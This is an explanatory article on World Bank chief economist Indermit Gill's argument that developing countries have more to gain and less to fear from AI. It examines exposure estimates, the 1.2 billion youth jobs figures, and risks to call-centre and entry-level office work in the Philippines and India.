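# Indermit Gill on AI, automation and jobs in developing countries

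## Who is Indermit Gill, and what jobs problem does he start from?

Indermit Gill is an Indian-born economist who served as chief economist of the World Bank Group from September 2022 until he retired at the end of August 2026. The Bank lends to and advises developing countries, which it classifies as low- or middle-income. In his last months in office, Gill argued that these countries have more to gain and less to fear from artificial intelligence than rich ones do, though he also warned that AI could close off call-centre and entry-level office work. He was already worried that growth in developing countries had been slowing for decades and that a record number of young people there were about to reach working age.

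### Career and office

Gill holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago. According to his World Bank biography, he led the 2009 edition of the World Development Report, the Bank's annual flagship study, and coined the phrase "middle-income trap" for the tendency of economies to stop catching up once they are no longer poor but not yet rich. From 2016 to 2021 he was a professor of public policy at Duke University and a non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He then returned to the Bank as a vice president and became chief economist about a year later.

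The trap still shapes how he thinks about technology. In OMFIF's *Looking back, looking forward* (2026), an interview with a think tank on central banking and economic policy, Gill said that income per person in the median middle-income economy was about 6 percent of the American level in the 1970s or 1980s, and still about 6 percent in 2024. His remedy is investment, then "infusion", then innovation. In CSIS's *Rebalancing and Reform featuring Indermit Gill* (2025), he explained infusion as copying and adapting technologies from abroad before a country spends heavily on inventing its own. Most developing countries will import AI, so infusion applies directly to it.

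The chief economist runs the Bank's research arm, Development Economics, which produces its growth forecasts, its comparisons of business regulation and the World Development Report. Governments have reason to listen because the Bank also lends them money and uses this research to decide what to finance and which reforms to recommend. But they can ignore it, and Gill has complained that policymakers "mostly stood still" while growth weakened. Not everything the research arm publishes represents his own views, since staff economists write the large reports under his guidance and he signs the forewords.

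Shalal (2026) reported for Reuters in May, in *World Bank chief economist Indermit Gill retiring in August, internal memo says*, that the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had told staff that Gill was leaving. The Ghanaian Times' *World Bank names Nobel laureate as chief economist* (2026) confirmed in September that he had left. Michael Kremer of the University of Chicago, a Nobel laureate for experimental work on poverty, succeeded him on 1 October. The World Bank (2026) credits Kremer's research on digital agriculture and AI-based weather forecasting with informing government programmes that have reached more than 50 million people. Gill appears to have made no public remarks on AI since retiring. One of his last was the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), whose main claim is that developing economies can gain greatly from AI without building the largest models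 themselves.

### A decade of lost ground

Gill described the slowdown in his foreword to the June 2025 edition of *Global Economic Prospects*, the World Bank's regular forecast. Growth in developing economies averaged 5.9 percent a year in the 2000s, 5.1 percent in the 2010s and 3.7 percent in the 2020s, a decade then only half over. Growth in world trade fell from 5.1 to 4.6 to 2.6 percent over the same periods. Gill expected output per person in rich economies to return by 2027 to roughly the level forecast before the COVID-19 pandemic. In developing economies, he expected it to be 6 percent below the pre-pandemic forecast, and those other than China might need about two decades to make up the loss.

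He blames the pandemic and the shocks that followed for only part of this. In the CSIS interview he pointed first to slower forces. East Asian populations are ageing, and many countries relied on heavy investment that produced less growth with each dollar. Those countries then needed to use labour and capital more efficiently, and increasingly failed to. He also thinks governments had been well served by a consensus supporting markets, sound public finances and open trade, and then abandoned it. That reading of economic history is contested, and it explains why his advice on AI so often comes back to ordinary economic policy.

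In July 2026, David Marsh, OMFIF's chairman, reminded Gill that he had warned of a "wasted decade" two years earlier and had since written that the 2020s would be one. The June 2026 edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* uses a narrower phrase, "nearly a lost decade of convergence", where convergence means poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Incomes in many of these poorer countries have risen, but they have stopped gaining on incomes in the rich world, especially outside China and India.

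Gill told OMFIF that the Bank expected developing economies to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, but by only 2.6 percent without China and India. He put growth in income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at roughly zero over the previous decade or so. He wrote in 2025 that the poorest countries would suffer most, but a year later the World Bank forecast 5.4 percent growth in 2026 for low-income countries, against 3.9 percent for middle-income ones. This is partly because the figures are for total output, which rises much faster than output per person in countries with fast-growing populations.

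### How many young people, and how many jobs?

In the same 2025 foreword, Gill expected the working-age population of sub-Saharan Africa to nearly double by 2050, growing by more than 600 million, an increase no region has experienced over any 25-year period. South Asia would add nearly 300 million people of working age, and the Middle East and North Africa more than 100 million.

A year later the Bank devoted its annual research conference to the subject. Gill opened and closed the two-day event, according to its programme, *Jobs for the Next Generation* (World Bank 2026). The slides for his opening remarks, *Jobs for the next generation* (Gill 2026), call sub-Saharan Africa the region "least prepared" for such a task in history. Its largest cohort of young people arrives between 2026 and 2035, but Gill calls its potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, "way too low". He added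 that the countries with the youngest workforces tend to have the worst conditions for business.

Faster growth would raise employment only modestly. Gill's slides note that employment has grown much more slowly than output, with the widest gaps in East and South Asia. *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs*, a Center for Global Development critique of the Bank's work on employment, cites a figure from the Bank's own appendix: in developing economies, an extra percentage point of output growth brings about 0.2 points of employment growth, half the rate in advanced economies. At that ratio, raising output growth from its 2020s rate back to its 2000s rate would add less than half a percentage point a year to employment growth. Gill's two worries are therefore partly separate, and a technology that restored growth could still leave many people without work.

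Public discussion of the problem usually focuses on two numbers, 1.2 billion young people and 400 million jobs. Banga uses both constantly, but the jobs figure and the timeframe vary between sources. In a May 2026 conversation in Singapore, the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, the interviewer said that 400 million jobs would appear "in the next decade". Banga corrected her, saying the period was fifteen years, the time in which 1.2 billion people would turn about 18. He repeated the fifteen years in June, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stephen C. Freidheim Symposium on Global Economics* (2026). He wrote "10 to 15 years" in an article for the World Bank, and said "the coming decade" when he announced Kremer's appointment. A notice for an April event, the Atlantic Council's *Ajay Banga on the World Bank Group’s jobs agenda and global development* (2026), gives 420 million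 jobs over ten years.

The figures come from a study by three Bank economists, Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026), in *The Global Jobs Challenge*, for which Gill wrote the foreword. The 1.2 billion is the number of people in developing economies who will be aged 15 to 24 in 2035, according to United Nations population projections. This is why the economists describe them as young people "reaching working age" over the decade from 2025. Banga counts from 18 instead of 15, which explains some of the difference, since the youngest of them will not turn 18 until about 2038. In a shorter note published in March 2026, Chrimes and colleagues place just over 330 million of the 1.2 billion in sub-Saharan Africa, about 280 million each in South Asia and in East Asia and the Pacific, and 170 million in the Middle East and North Africa.

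The projection of 1.2 billion is fairly reliable because nearly everyone it counts had already been born when the economists wrote. But it is the size of an age group, not the amount by which the workforce will grow. Developing economies already had about 960 million people of that age in 2000.

The 400 million figure is much weaker, and Banga usually describes it wrongly. Chrimes and colleagues estimated what the 1.2 billion would be doing in 2035, not how many jobs developing economies would create. They call the estimate an "illustrative extrapolation", and it is highly sensitive to its assumptions. It has just over 400 million in work and about 300 million outside employment, education and training. According to the Center for Global Development, the remaining 500 million or so would still be studying or training, many of them having only just reached working age.

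Banga subtracts 400 million from 1.2 billion and calls the result a gap of 800 million jobs. He allows for error in the forecast, joking at the Council on Foreign Relations that economists may be wrong, but not "by 800 million". The bigger problem is that most of the 800 million are students and trainees, who should not be counted as short of a job. The other 300 million, a quarter of the age group, would be a better measure of the shortfall, though even that includes people who are not looking for work, such as parents at home with small children. For comparison, UN News (2026) reported that 27.9 percent of young people in low-income countries were neither working nor studying.

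The problem is still large. Three hundred million is close to the population of the United States, and the number of people in work doesn't measure what they earn. UN News reported that nearly 300 million workers worldwide live on less than $3 a day.

### Jobs as the Bank's organising aim

Banga has made employment the centre of the Bank's strategy. He says its mission is still to end poverty, but that separate campaigns for climate, schooling, health and gender had fragmented the effort, and that a job gives a person dignity as well as income. Gill's account puts more emphasis on the Bank's institutional politics. He told OMFIF that when he returned from Duke, rich shareholders were happy with the Bank's attention to climate change and the poorest countries were happy with extra cheap finance, but the emerging markets, with about 70 percent of the world's people, felt neglected. He thought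 they were right. He thinks the Bank has since returned to growth, job creation and poverty reduction, and he called the Trump administration's demand that it do so "a huge positive".

The programme has three parts. First, the Bank wants governments to build infrastructure, which it defines to include schools and health care as well as roads and power. Second, it wants them to improve conditions for business by clarifying land, labour and bankruptcy law and reducing corruption. Third, it wants to attract private capital, with the help of products such as political risk insurance. Banga insists on that order because investors will not keep putting money into a country without reliable power or predictable rules. The World Bank and the African Development Bank have promised electricity to 300 million Africans by 2030, and in May 2026 Banga said the two banks had reached 50 million.

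Chrimes and colleagues support the approach with five episodes, in Australia, Chile, Colombia, South Korea and Singapore, when employment grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year, about twice the usual pace in those countries. They chose the episodes because job growth was strong, so the cases cannot show how often similar reforms failed elsewhere. Australia and Singapore were also already rich.

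The Bank favours five sectors: infrastructure and energy, agribusiness, health care, tourism, and manufacturing that adds value to raw materials. One of several reasons its economists give is that these sectors "may be less susceptible to automation".

Gill's conference slides are slightly at odds with this agenda. The five sectors employ about 43 percent of workers, and most poor people work outside them. About 62 percent of the extremely poor who work are in agriculture, and 70 percent are self-employed or work in a household business. They work almost as much as people who are better off but earn less. Banga defines a job as any productive livelihood, including a small farm, and on a loose reading of that definition many poor people already have jobs. Gill called the International Labour Organization's definition of a job "unhelpful" and wanted one that included minimum standards. He told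 the conference that getting a job is only the first step to prosperity.

### Where AI comes in

If low earnings are as much of a problem as missing jobs, it matters a great deal whether AI takes over people's work or makes them better at it. Economists use three terms for this. Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or help with the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it there. Automation means AI does those tasks in place of the worker. Augmentation means AI makes workers more capable while they stay in the job.

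Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, though people often read it that way. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) cites research by the International Monetary Fund, which she heads, in which roughly 40 percent of the world's jobs count as exposed. She also writes that there is so far "no apparent impact on the job market", although she expects the nature of work to change faster from now on.

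Gill wrote about automation before generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech, came into wide use. In Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (January 2020), he treated AI as a race between the United States, China and the European Union, and expected the United States to win. He argued that automation tends to shrink workers' share of income without causing mass unemployment, and that countries can rarely leapfrog a technology as general as electricity or AI.

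## Why does he expect AI to help more workers than it displaces in poorer countries?

By 2026 Gill was more hopeful about AI than he had been in 2020, at least for poorer countries. He reasoned that generative AI can replace few workers there because it mainly does office tasks, while most of them farm, trade or do manual work in tiny businesses. It can also give them cheap access to knowledge that used to require an expert. In his foreword to the World Bank's World Development Report on AI, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" than richer ones. There is much stronger evidence that they have less to fear than that they have more to gain.

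### From farm work to cheap expertise

Gaurav Nayyar, a World Bank economist, led the team that wrote the report. The team notes that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of these small businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality.

Earlier machines mostly did routine work, either clerical tasks on a computer or repetitive physical tasks in a factory. Generative AI can draft, analyse and advise, which programmers could never reduce to fixed rules. Most of that work is in software, finance, management and administration, which employ a small share of workers in developing countries.

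The expected benefit comes from poorer countries' shortage of skilled people, because economists expect a technology to do the most good where the resource it adds to is scarcest. Training a doctor takes almost a decade, and a country that starts expanding its professions today will wait a generation for the full results. The World Bank team describes several ways AI could ease the shortage sooner. It could take over the hardest parts of a job, so that a junior insurance officer could run a branch while software handled risk and compliance. It could also let specialists hand tasks to junior staff. For example, a junior farm adviser with an AI tool could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to take a trained agronomist. And it could speed up work that people already do, such as grading homework.

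Nayyar's team presents these as possibilities drawn from economic theory and says that evidence of cause and effect is still emerging. It also describes two cases in which similar technology had opposite effects. In Kenya in 2023, researchers gave maize farmers a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about planting, pests and soil. The farmers had relied on occasional visits from government advisers for this advice, so the chatbot added a missing skill. At about the same time, AI at an Indian outsourcing firm began competing with customer service staff by looking up accounts and answering standard questions, which they already did. Gill's optimism depends on the Kenyan case being more typical.

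### Does it matter who pays for AI?

In July 2026 Gill gave OMFIF another reason for optimism, which is that poorer countries invest in AI differently. Hyperscalers, the American technology giants that run the largest data centres, have to convince investors that their spending will pay off. Gill said they do this by making production more efficient, which usually means spending less on other inputs such as skilled labour. He thinks this raises legitimate worries in rich countries about unemployed graduates and workers' falling share of national income. Elsewhere, investment in AI is smaller and more spread out. He expects it to help small businesses and farms, and to complement skilled workers instead of replacing them, at least "for 90% of the economy".

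The World Bank team expects five hyperscalers to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. There is also some evidence that AI shifts income away from workers. The team cites a study of European regions by Minniti and colleagues, in which each doubling of AI innovation was associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 percent in labour's share of income.

But it is hard to see why the source of the money should determine what happens to a job. The hyperscalers' customers decide whether to cut staff, and many of them are in developing countries, which had more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025. A firm in Manila can use a chatbot to help its employees or to replace some of them, however much the developer spent to build it. Developers can also recover their costs by selling tools that make workers more productive. Low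 wages would be a more direct reason to expect less automation, since an employer saves little by replacing a low-paid worker.

Gill did not say where his 90 percent figure came from. It resembles the share of workers in tiny businesses, but that share measures employment rather than the economy, and it leaves out upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil.

### How economists score a job

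Researchers measure exposure by breaking each occupation into tasks and judging how far AI could do each one. The World Bank team uses scores that Gmyrek and colleagues published in 2025 for 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations, taken from an international classification of jobs. Gmyrek's team used surveys, expert analysis and Polish data on the tasks in each occupation to judge how feasible it would be to automate each task with generative AI.

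Each occupation's exposure rating depends on its average score and on how much the scores vary among its tasks. If nearly every task scores high, AI could do most of the job, and the occupation goes into the highest of four bands. If the average is fairly low but the scores vary widely, AI could do some tasks while a person still did the rest, and the occupation goes into the lowest band. Occupations below all four bands count as not exposed.

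Economists get a national figure by adding up the workers in each group of occupations. If clerks in a highly exposed occupation make up 3 percent of a country's workforce, they add three percentage points to its share of highly exposed jobs. The World Bank's averages cover 137 countries, 47 of them high-income. Its economists treat high exposure as more likely to lead to automation, and medium exposure to augmentation. They refer readers to a 2026 paper by Gmyrek and colleagues for the exact boundary between the two.

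Nayyar's team acknowledges several limits. A score relies on descriptions of current jobs, so it goes out of date as AI improves and leaves out jobs that AI creates. It also depends on the judgement of experts or AI models, which can be wrong. Six versions of the leading measures agree fairly well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.91, but researchers built most of them in similar ways, so they may share errors.

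The same job title can also cover different work. The team found that people in computing jobs in developing countries do more routine manual tasks and less analysis than those in rich countries. A score based on job title alone would overstate how much of their work AI could do.

### How many jobs would AI automate or enhance?

In its press release for the report, the World Bank (2026) said that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It said that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in high-income ones. Applied to two imaginary workforces of 100 million people each, the percentages give these numbers:

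| Country type | At risk of automation | Enhanced by AI | Little or no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | 4.5 million | 16.2 million | 79.3 million |
| High-income | 14.2 million | 18.7 million | 67.1 million |

In the developing country, AI would enhance 3.6 jobs for every one it put at risk, compared with only 1.3 in the rich country. This is the best support for Gill's view that AI will help more workers than it displaces. But the rich country still has more enhanced jobs, so the figures do not show that developing countries have more to gain.

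The exposure figures also provide little information about the people Gill most often has in mind. Most farmers and labourers probably belong to the 79 million with little or no exposure. They could still benefit from predictive AI, such as a rain forecast that tells them when to plant, but the figures cover only generative AI. The "one out of every six" jobs that Gill says AI would enhance therefore doesn't measure how many farmers would get better advice.

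In his foreword, Gill writes that "less than a tenth" of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to automation, compared with "more than a third" in high-income ones. The figure for developing countries is loose but consistent with 4.5 percent, while the one for rich countries is inconsistent with 14.2 percent. With Gill's figure, more than 33 million jobs in the example above would be at risk, instead of 14.2 million.

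The definitions do not explain this discrepancy. In the World Bank report, the jobs at risk of automation are the highly exposed ones. In rich countries, these and the enhanced jobs together make up 32.9 percent, almost a third. Gill may have compared the jobs at risk in developing countries with all the exposed jobs in rich ones, which would exaggerate the contrast, or he may have used another measure. The figures of 4.5 and 14.2 percent are safer because they come with a stated method.

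Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI vary widely. The International Monetary Fund puts it at 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in developing ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank's totals are about 33 percent for high-income countries and 21 percent for developing ones. Gill's argument depends only on exposure being lower in poorer countries, which is true of both sets of estimates.

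Early hiring data are also consistent with Gill's expectation. Huang and colleagues studied online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for the jobs that AI could most easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries. In developing countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nayyar's team attributes this partly to slower adoption of AI, so some of the protection would disappear if developing countries followed Gill's advice and adopted it quickly.

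### Would poorer countries gain more?

Gill told OMFIF that electricity had raised growth by about one percentage point a year and computing by about half as much. He said early World Bank estimates put AI's effect somewhere between the two, with many of the gains arriving only in the 2030s. He thought AI could return the world economy to its growth rates of the 2010s if adoption was modest, and to those of the 2000s if it was high.

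His deputy Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm had reviewed the evidence in June, in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). They say electricity raised annual productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points and computing by about 0.5. Estimates for AI, mostly for the United States, range from 0.07 points a year to one point or more, and Kose and Stamm take 0.6 as the midpoint. Most of the American studies assume a one-time gain in productivity spread over about a decade, so growth would not stay higher permanently.

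Gill's modest case fits these numbers. Kose and Stamm expect the world's potential growth to average 2.2 percent a year in the 2020s, and adding 0.6 points gives 2.8 percent, the average for the 2010s. His high case does not fit, because even a full extra point gives 3.2 percent, short of the 3.6 percent of the 2000s.

Growth passes that mark only in Kose and Stamm's most optimistic scenario, in which AI adds nearly two percentage points a year to productivity growth, about twice the effect of electricity. Their scenarios assume equal productivity gains everywhere, which they call "especially optimistic" for developing economies.

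Nayyar's team at the World Bank estimated the gains for rich and developing countries separately, with a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu had applied to the United States:

*gain for the whole economy = gain in the affected tasks × those tasks' share of output*

AI's effect on an economy's productivity depends partly on how much of its output comes from tasks AI can affect. If AI makes those tasks 20 percent more productive, the economy gains 1 percent when they account for 5 percent of output and 3 percent when they account for 15 percent. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such tasks, and their firms use AI less. Across 52 countries, the team found that expected productivity gains were more than twice as large in advanced economies. Lower adoption explains about two-thirds of the difference, and the smaller share of affected tasks explains the rest. Developing countries have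 less office work, which protects them from automation but also limits their gains from AI.

In the team's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in the 2020s, returning them to roughly their pace in the 2010s. But in advanced economies, potential growth would rise from 1.2 to as much as 3.6 percent. Developing economies would then grow only 1.3 points faster than rich ones, instead of 2.9 points faster without AI. After what Gill regards as a lost decade, AI could make them richer while slowing their progress in catching up. Even these gains may come late, because the estimates are averages for a decade that is more than half over and Gill expects many of the benefits in the 2030s.

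Gill could reasonably reply that the method values tasks by their present share of output, though he has not put it in these terms. If a district has no agronomist, agronomy contributes almost nothing to its output, so cheaper advice barely counts in the calculation even if it saves a harvest. The estimates may therefore miss the benefits that matter most to his argument.

The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand about AI. On average, they expected it to raise their productivity by 21 percent within three years if it developed rapidly, compared with about 8 percent among American firms. If it developed more slowly, they expected only 2 percent, slightly less than American firms did. The survey left out informal businesses and those with fewer than five workers, where most people in poorer countries earn their living.

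Evidence from very small businesses is less encouraging. In a Kenyan experiment by Otis and colleagues, an AI mentor advised business owners. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while struggling ones did worse. The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice that did not suit them, whereas the stronger ones got more specific advice from the AI and used it better. This conflicts with Gill's expectation that AI will help most where expertise is scarcest. Results from office work look better. Kose and Stamm cite a study in which AI assistance raised the productivity of customer-support agents in the Philippines by 15 percent. An agent with a defined task and a customer on the line may find it easier to recognise a bad suggestion than a shopkeeper deciding what to stock.

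### What if AI learns manual work?

The claim that developing countries have less to fear depends on AI remaining mainly an office technology. Nayyar's team modelled what could happen by 2035 if it did not. In the World Bank report's moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and the exposed share of employment in developing countries reaches 25 percent. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10 percent a year because robots and other machines become able to do manual work. By 2035, this exposes three-quarters of all occupations, including many in farming and manufacturing, and more than half of employment in developing countries.

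For the workforce of 100 million, that means more than 50 million exposed jobs, compared with about 21 million in the headline figures. The team does not estimate how many of these jobs AI would automate. If the share of exposed jobs at risk stayed as it is now, about 11 million would be at risk. That share could easily be higher, because a robot could pick a farmer's crop instead of only giving advice, as a chatbot does.

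The team considers the moderate scenario more likely, and it chose the 10 percent rate to illustrate a possibility, not to forecast progress in robotics. Farm robots would also have to compete with very low wages and work where power and repairs are unreliable. But workers could lose out even if no robots are used in their country. The team warns that smarter robots could make cheap labour less of an advantage in manufacturing, making it harder for poorer countries to create factory jobs through exports.

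Gill's case could also weaken if AI gets better at office work. A job counts as enhanced if AI can do some of its tasks but not the rest. Nayyar's team cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every seven months. As agents take on longer sequences of work, some enhanced jobs could become candidates for automation. If half of the 16.2 million enhanced jobs in the example became candidates, the number at risk would rise from 4.5 million to 12.6 million, close to the figure for a rich country today.

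Economic success would also increase exposure. Workers in developing countries are partly protected from AI because so few of them yet have the office jobs they hope to get, but more people usually move into office work as countries grow richer. When the team added such a shift to its moderate scenario, exposure in developing countries rose to just over 30 percent by 2035.

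## What does he fear for call centres, software and other office jobs?

In his foreword to the World Development Report, Gill warned that AI could close off "a promising route to middle-class employment" by threatening call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. Few people in developing countries work in offices, but governments there have been counting on office work to build a middle class. His warning is a single sentence, with no country or number, and it comes first in a list of dangers that includes water shortages and political repression. He then argued that these dangers only strengthen the case for acting quickly on AI. The evidence supports his warning more strongly than that conclusion, because companies abroad decide what happens to many of these jobs.

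### Growth without factories

Most countries that became rich moved workers from farms into factories first and into offices later. Factories need ports, machinery and a lot of reliable power. Business process outsourcing means doing work such as customer support or accounting for other firms, often in another country. It can start with an office building, a good internet connection and employees who speak the client's language. India's outsourcing industry grew largely through software and IT support, and the Philippines' through call centres. Both countries could sell to rich customers abroad while most people at home were still poor.

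The World Bank report opens its chapter on jobs with Perlah, a Filipina call-centre worker who helps customers of an American bank open accounts and resolve card problems. The days are long and the work can be dull, but the pay is decent. An AI tool now monitors her calls and suggests answers, some useful and some wrong. Her clients still mostly prefer to talk to a person, but she wonders how long that will last.

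The report puts employment in her sector at about 1.3 million, without giving a year. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reported a higher figure of 1.68 million full-time employees, citing the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, the trade body for contact centres and business process firms. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, gives about 1.9 million for the wider industry, which includes IT services, and revenue of $40 billion in 2025, or about $21,000 per worker.

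In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

More people in developing countries were also finding such work. Nayyar's team sorted economic sectors into four groups by their exposure to AI and measured how each group's share of employment changed between 2012 and 2023. The share rose in the most exposed sectors, which are small, and fell in the least exposed. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, the figures mainly show that the route Gill describes was working before generative AI arrived. They are weak evidence that AI is harmless or good for employment.

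### Fewer openings in South Asia

Job advertisements give an earlier signal. Huang and colleagues found no clear fall in them in developing countries after ChatGPT's release. But they averaged 42 economies, most of which export few office services, so the average could easily hide heavy losses in one industry in a few countries. Nayyar's team cautions that the data do not fully represent developing countries and that displacement may be concentrated in particular sectors.

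The team's report also looks more closely at South Asia, using job advertisements from 196,202 firms that were already hiring before ChatGPT came out. World Bank economists compared hiring before and after the release at different levels of exposure to AI. Going from the lower quartile of exposure to the upper quartile meant 1.6 percent fewer advertisements.

They then divided the firms into local businesses with no foreign customers, firms that supplied customers abroad, and affiliates of multinationals with headquarters outside South Asia. Hiring slowed more among the globally connected firms than among the local ones. Nayyar's team suggests that a multinational can easily move an automated task to another country, whereas a local firm has nowhere to move it. It also points out that local firms have been slower to adopt AI. If that is the main reason for the difference, their hiring could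 slow later.

A fall of 1.6 percent across all jobs is small, but the same research found that monthly listings dropped by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations where AI could most readily do the work. Both figures measure job advertisements, not redundancies. An employer that stops advertising may keep all its current staff, so people looking for a first job are affected before anyone else.

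There is less evidence on India's software industry. The economist Ufuk Akcigit told a panel in India in February that entry-level coding jobs in the country's technology hubs were eroding rapidly, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026). Akcigit was an academic lead on the World Development Report until June. Johannes Zutt, a regional vice president of the World Bank, told the same panel that the Bank was advertising fewer junior professional jobs than a few years earlier.

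AI also creates software jobs, though seldom for beginners. In 2024, software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40 percent of the jobs requiring AI skills in low- and middle-income countries. India was among the leading middle-income countries for jobs requiring AI skills. But the World Bank notes that these jobs usually require advanced technical education, and in early 2025 their share of vacancies was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. India could therefore gain well-paid AI engineers and still have fewer jobs for new graduates who write routine code.

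### Can call centres shrink worldwide while Philippine ones grow?

The newest data on call centres seem to conflict. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest year-on-year fall was the steepest.

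In the Philippines, however, contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 percent, according to industry figures reported by The Straits Times.

Call-centre employment can fall worldwide while growing in the Philippines because the decline began in high-income countries. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3 percent fall would mean 530,000 fewer. Other countries could lose 590,000 while the Philippines gained 60,000. Some of the work may have moved to where wages are lower. In May, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still rising fast.

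Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment has also stalled or declined in middle-income countries since ChatGPT's release. It used to rise in step with other office and administrative work, and other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison cannot prove that AI is responsible. The Philippines may be doing better than its competitors, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls and stops at the end of 2025.

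AI may even have helped the Philippines so far. If it lets agents resolve problems faster, clients pay less per problem and may send more work. In the extreme case, which economists call the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. The effect on jobs depends on how much extra work arrives. If every Philippine agent became 15 percent more productive in a single year, as in the customer-support study mentioned earlier, the industry would need about 19 percent more work to expand its staff by 3.7 percent. With only 10 percent more work, it would need about 4 percent fewer people.

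Growth also doesn't rule out displacement. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that they might have hired more without AI. The industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an overambitious target. He is probably right, since the new target implies growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the actual rate. The lower target is therefore weak evidence of an AI shock.

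### When the client automates

Much of Gill's optimism comes from the kind of work people do in poorer countries, and slow adoption of AI there has provided part of the protection so far. Neither helps Perlah much, because she does office work paid for by an American bank. If the bank installs a voice agent to handle lost cards, fewer calls reach Manila, even if no company in the Philippines has bought any AI.

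In the World Bank's surveys, 24 percent of American firms used AI agents or automated their workflows with AI, compared with an average of 10 percent in six developing countries. The American figure is more relevant to workers whose employers serve American clients. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in July, named Microsoft and Uber among the companies turning to AI for customer service and said that India and the Philippines could suffer most.

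Research is divided on whether AI reduces outsourcing overall. The World Bank report cites Stapleton and O'Kane (2021), who found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries by raising productivity, but their study predates ChatGPT and so offers little evidence about generative AI. Bastos and Nayyar (2026), using American evidence, found no measurable effect. Betai and Chen (2026) found that AI displaced outsourced services on online platforms. This last result is more worrying, but it may not apply to call centres. A client can stop hiring a freelancer after one job, while a bank that outsources its customer service probably has a longer contract and more to lose from a bad replacement.

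Gill's answer to the danger looks weakest here. He urges developing countries to adopt AI quickly, and an outsourcing company that does so can offer lower prices and may keep its contracts, but it may still need fewer staff. Revelio Labs cites the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If the saving came entirely from needing less labour, the company would need between a third more work and double the work to keep everyone employed. Some clients could also buy the software themselves and drop the company altogether.

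Governments abroad can also take the work away. Punongbayan mentions the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which has bipartisan support, and proposals by the US Federal Communications Commission to bring call-centre work back to the United States. Clients might put off expanding in the Philippines even before any new rule takes effect. If Philippine hiring slows in the next few years, economists will have to separate the effect of US policy from that of AI.

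### How can a small share of jobs matter so much?

The 4.5 percent of jobs that the World Bank considers at risk of automation tend to be in large cities and often go to young people with degrees, and many of them bring in foreign currency. A developing country might absorb their loss without much difficulty if they were spread across villages, trades and age groups.

Online job advertisements in China from 2018 to 2024 offer some evidence on the first two points. They indicate that generative AI reduced demand most for entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities, according to the World Bank. A city that loses such jobs also loses some of the spending that supports its landlords, restaurants and drivers. These businesses and workers could suffer even though AI cannot do their work and the exposure figures do not count them.

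In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to what it would otherwise have been. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Employers mainly employed fewer young people and changed pay little. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work instead of assisting with it.

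But The Straits Times cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. It also cites a Stanford study from August, based on payroll data up to June 2026, that linked the gap for young workers largely to weaker hiring. The study describes its results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Total employment could easily stay flat while fewer young people find work, because they are a small part of the workforce and weaker hiring doesn't show up as layoffs.

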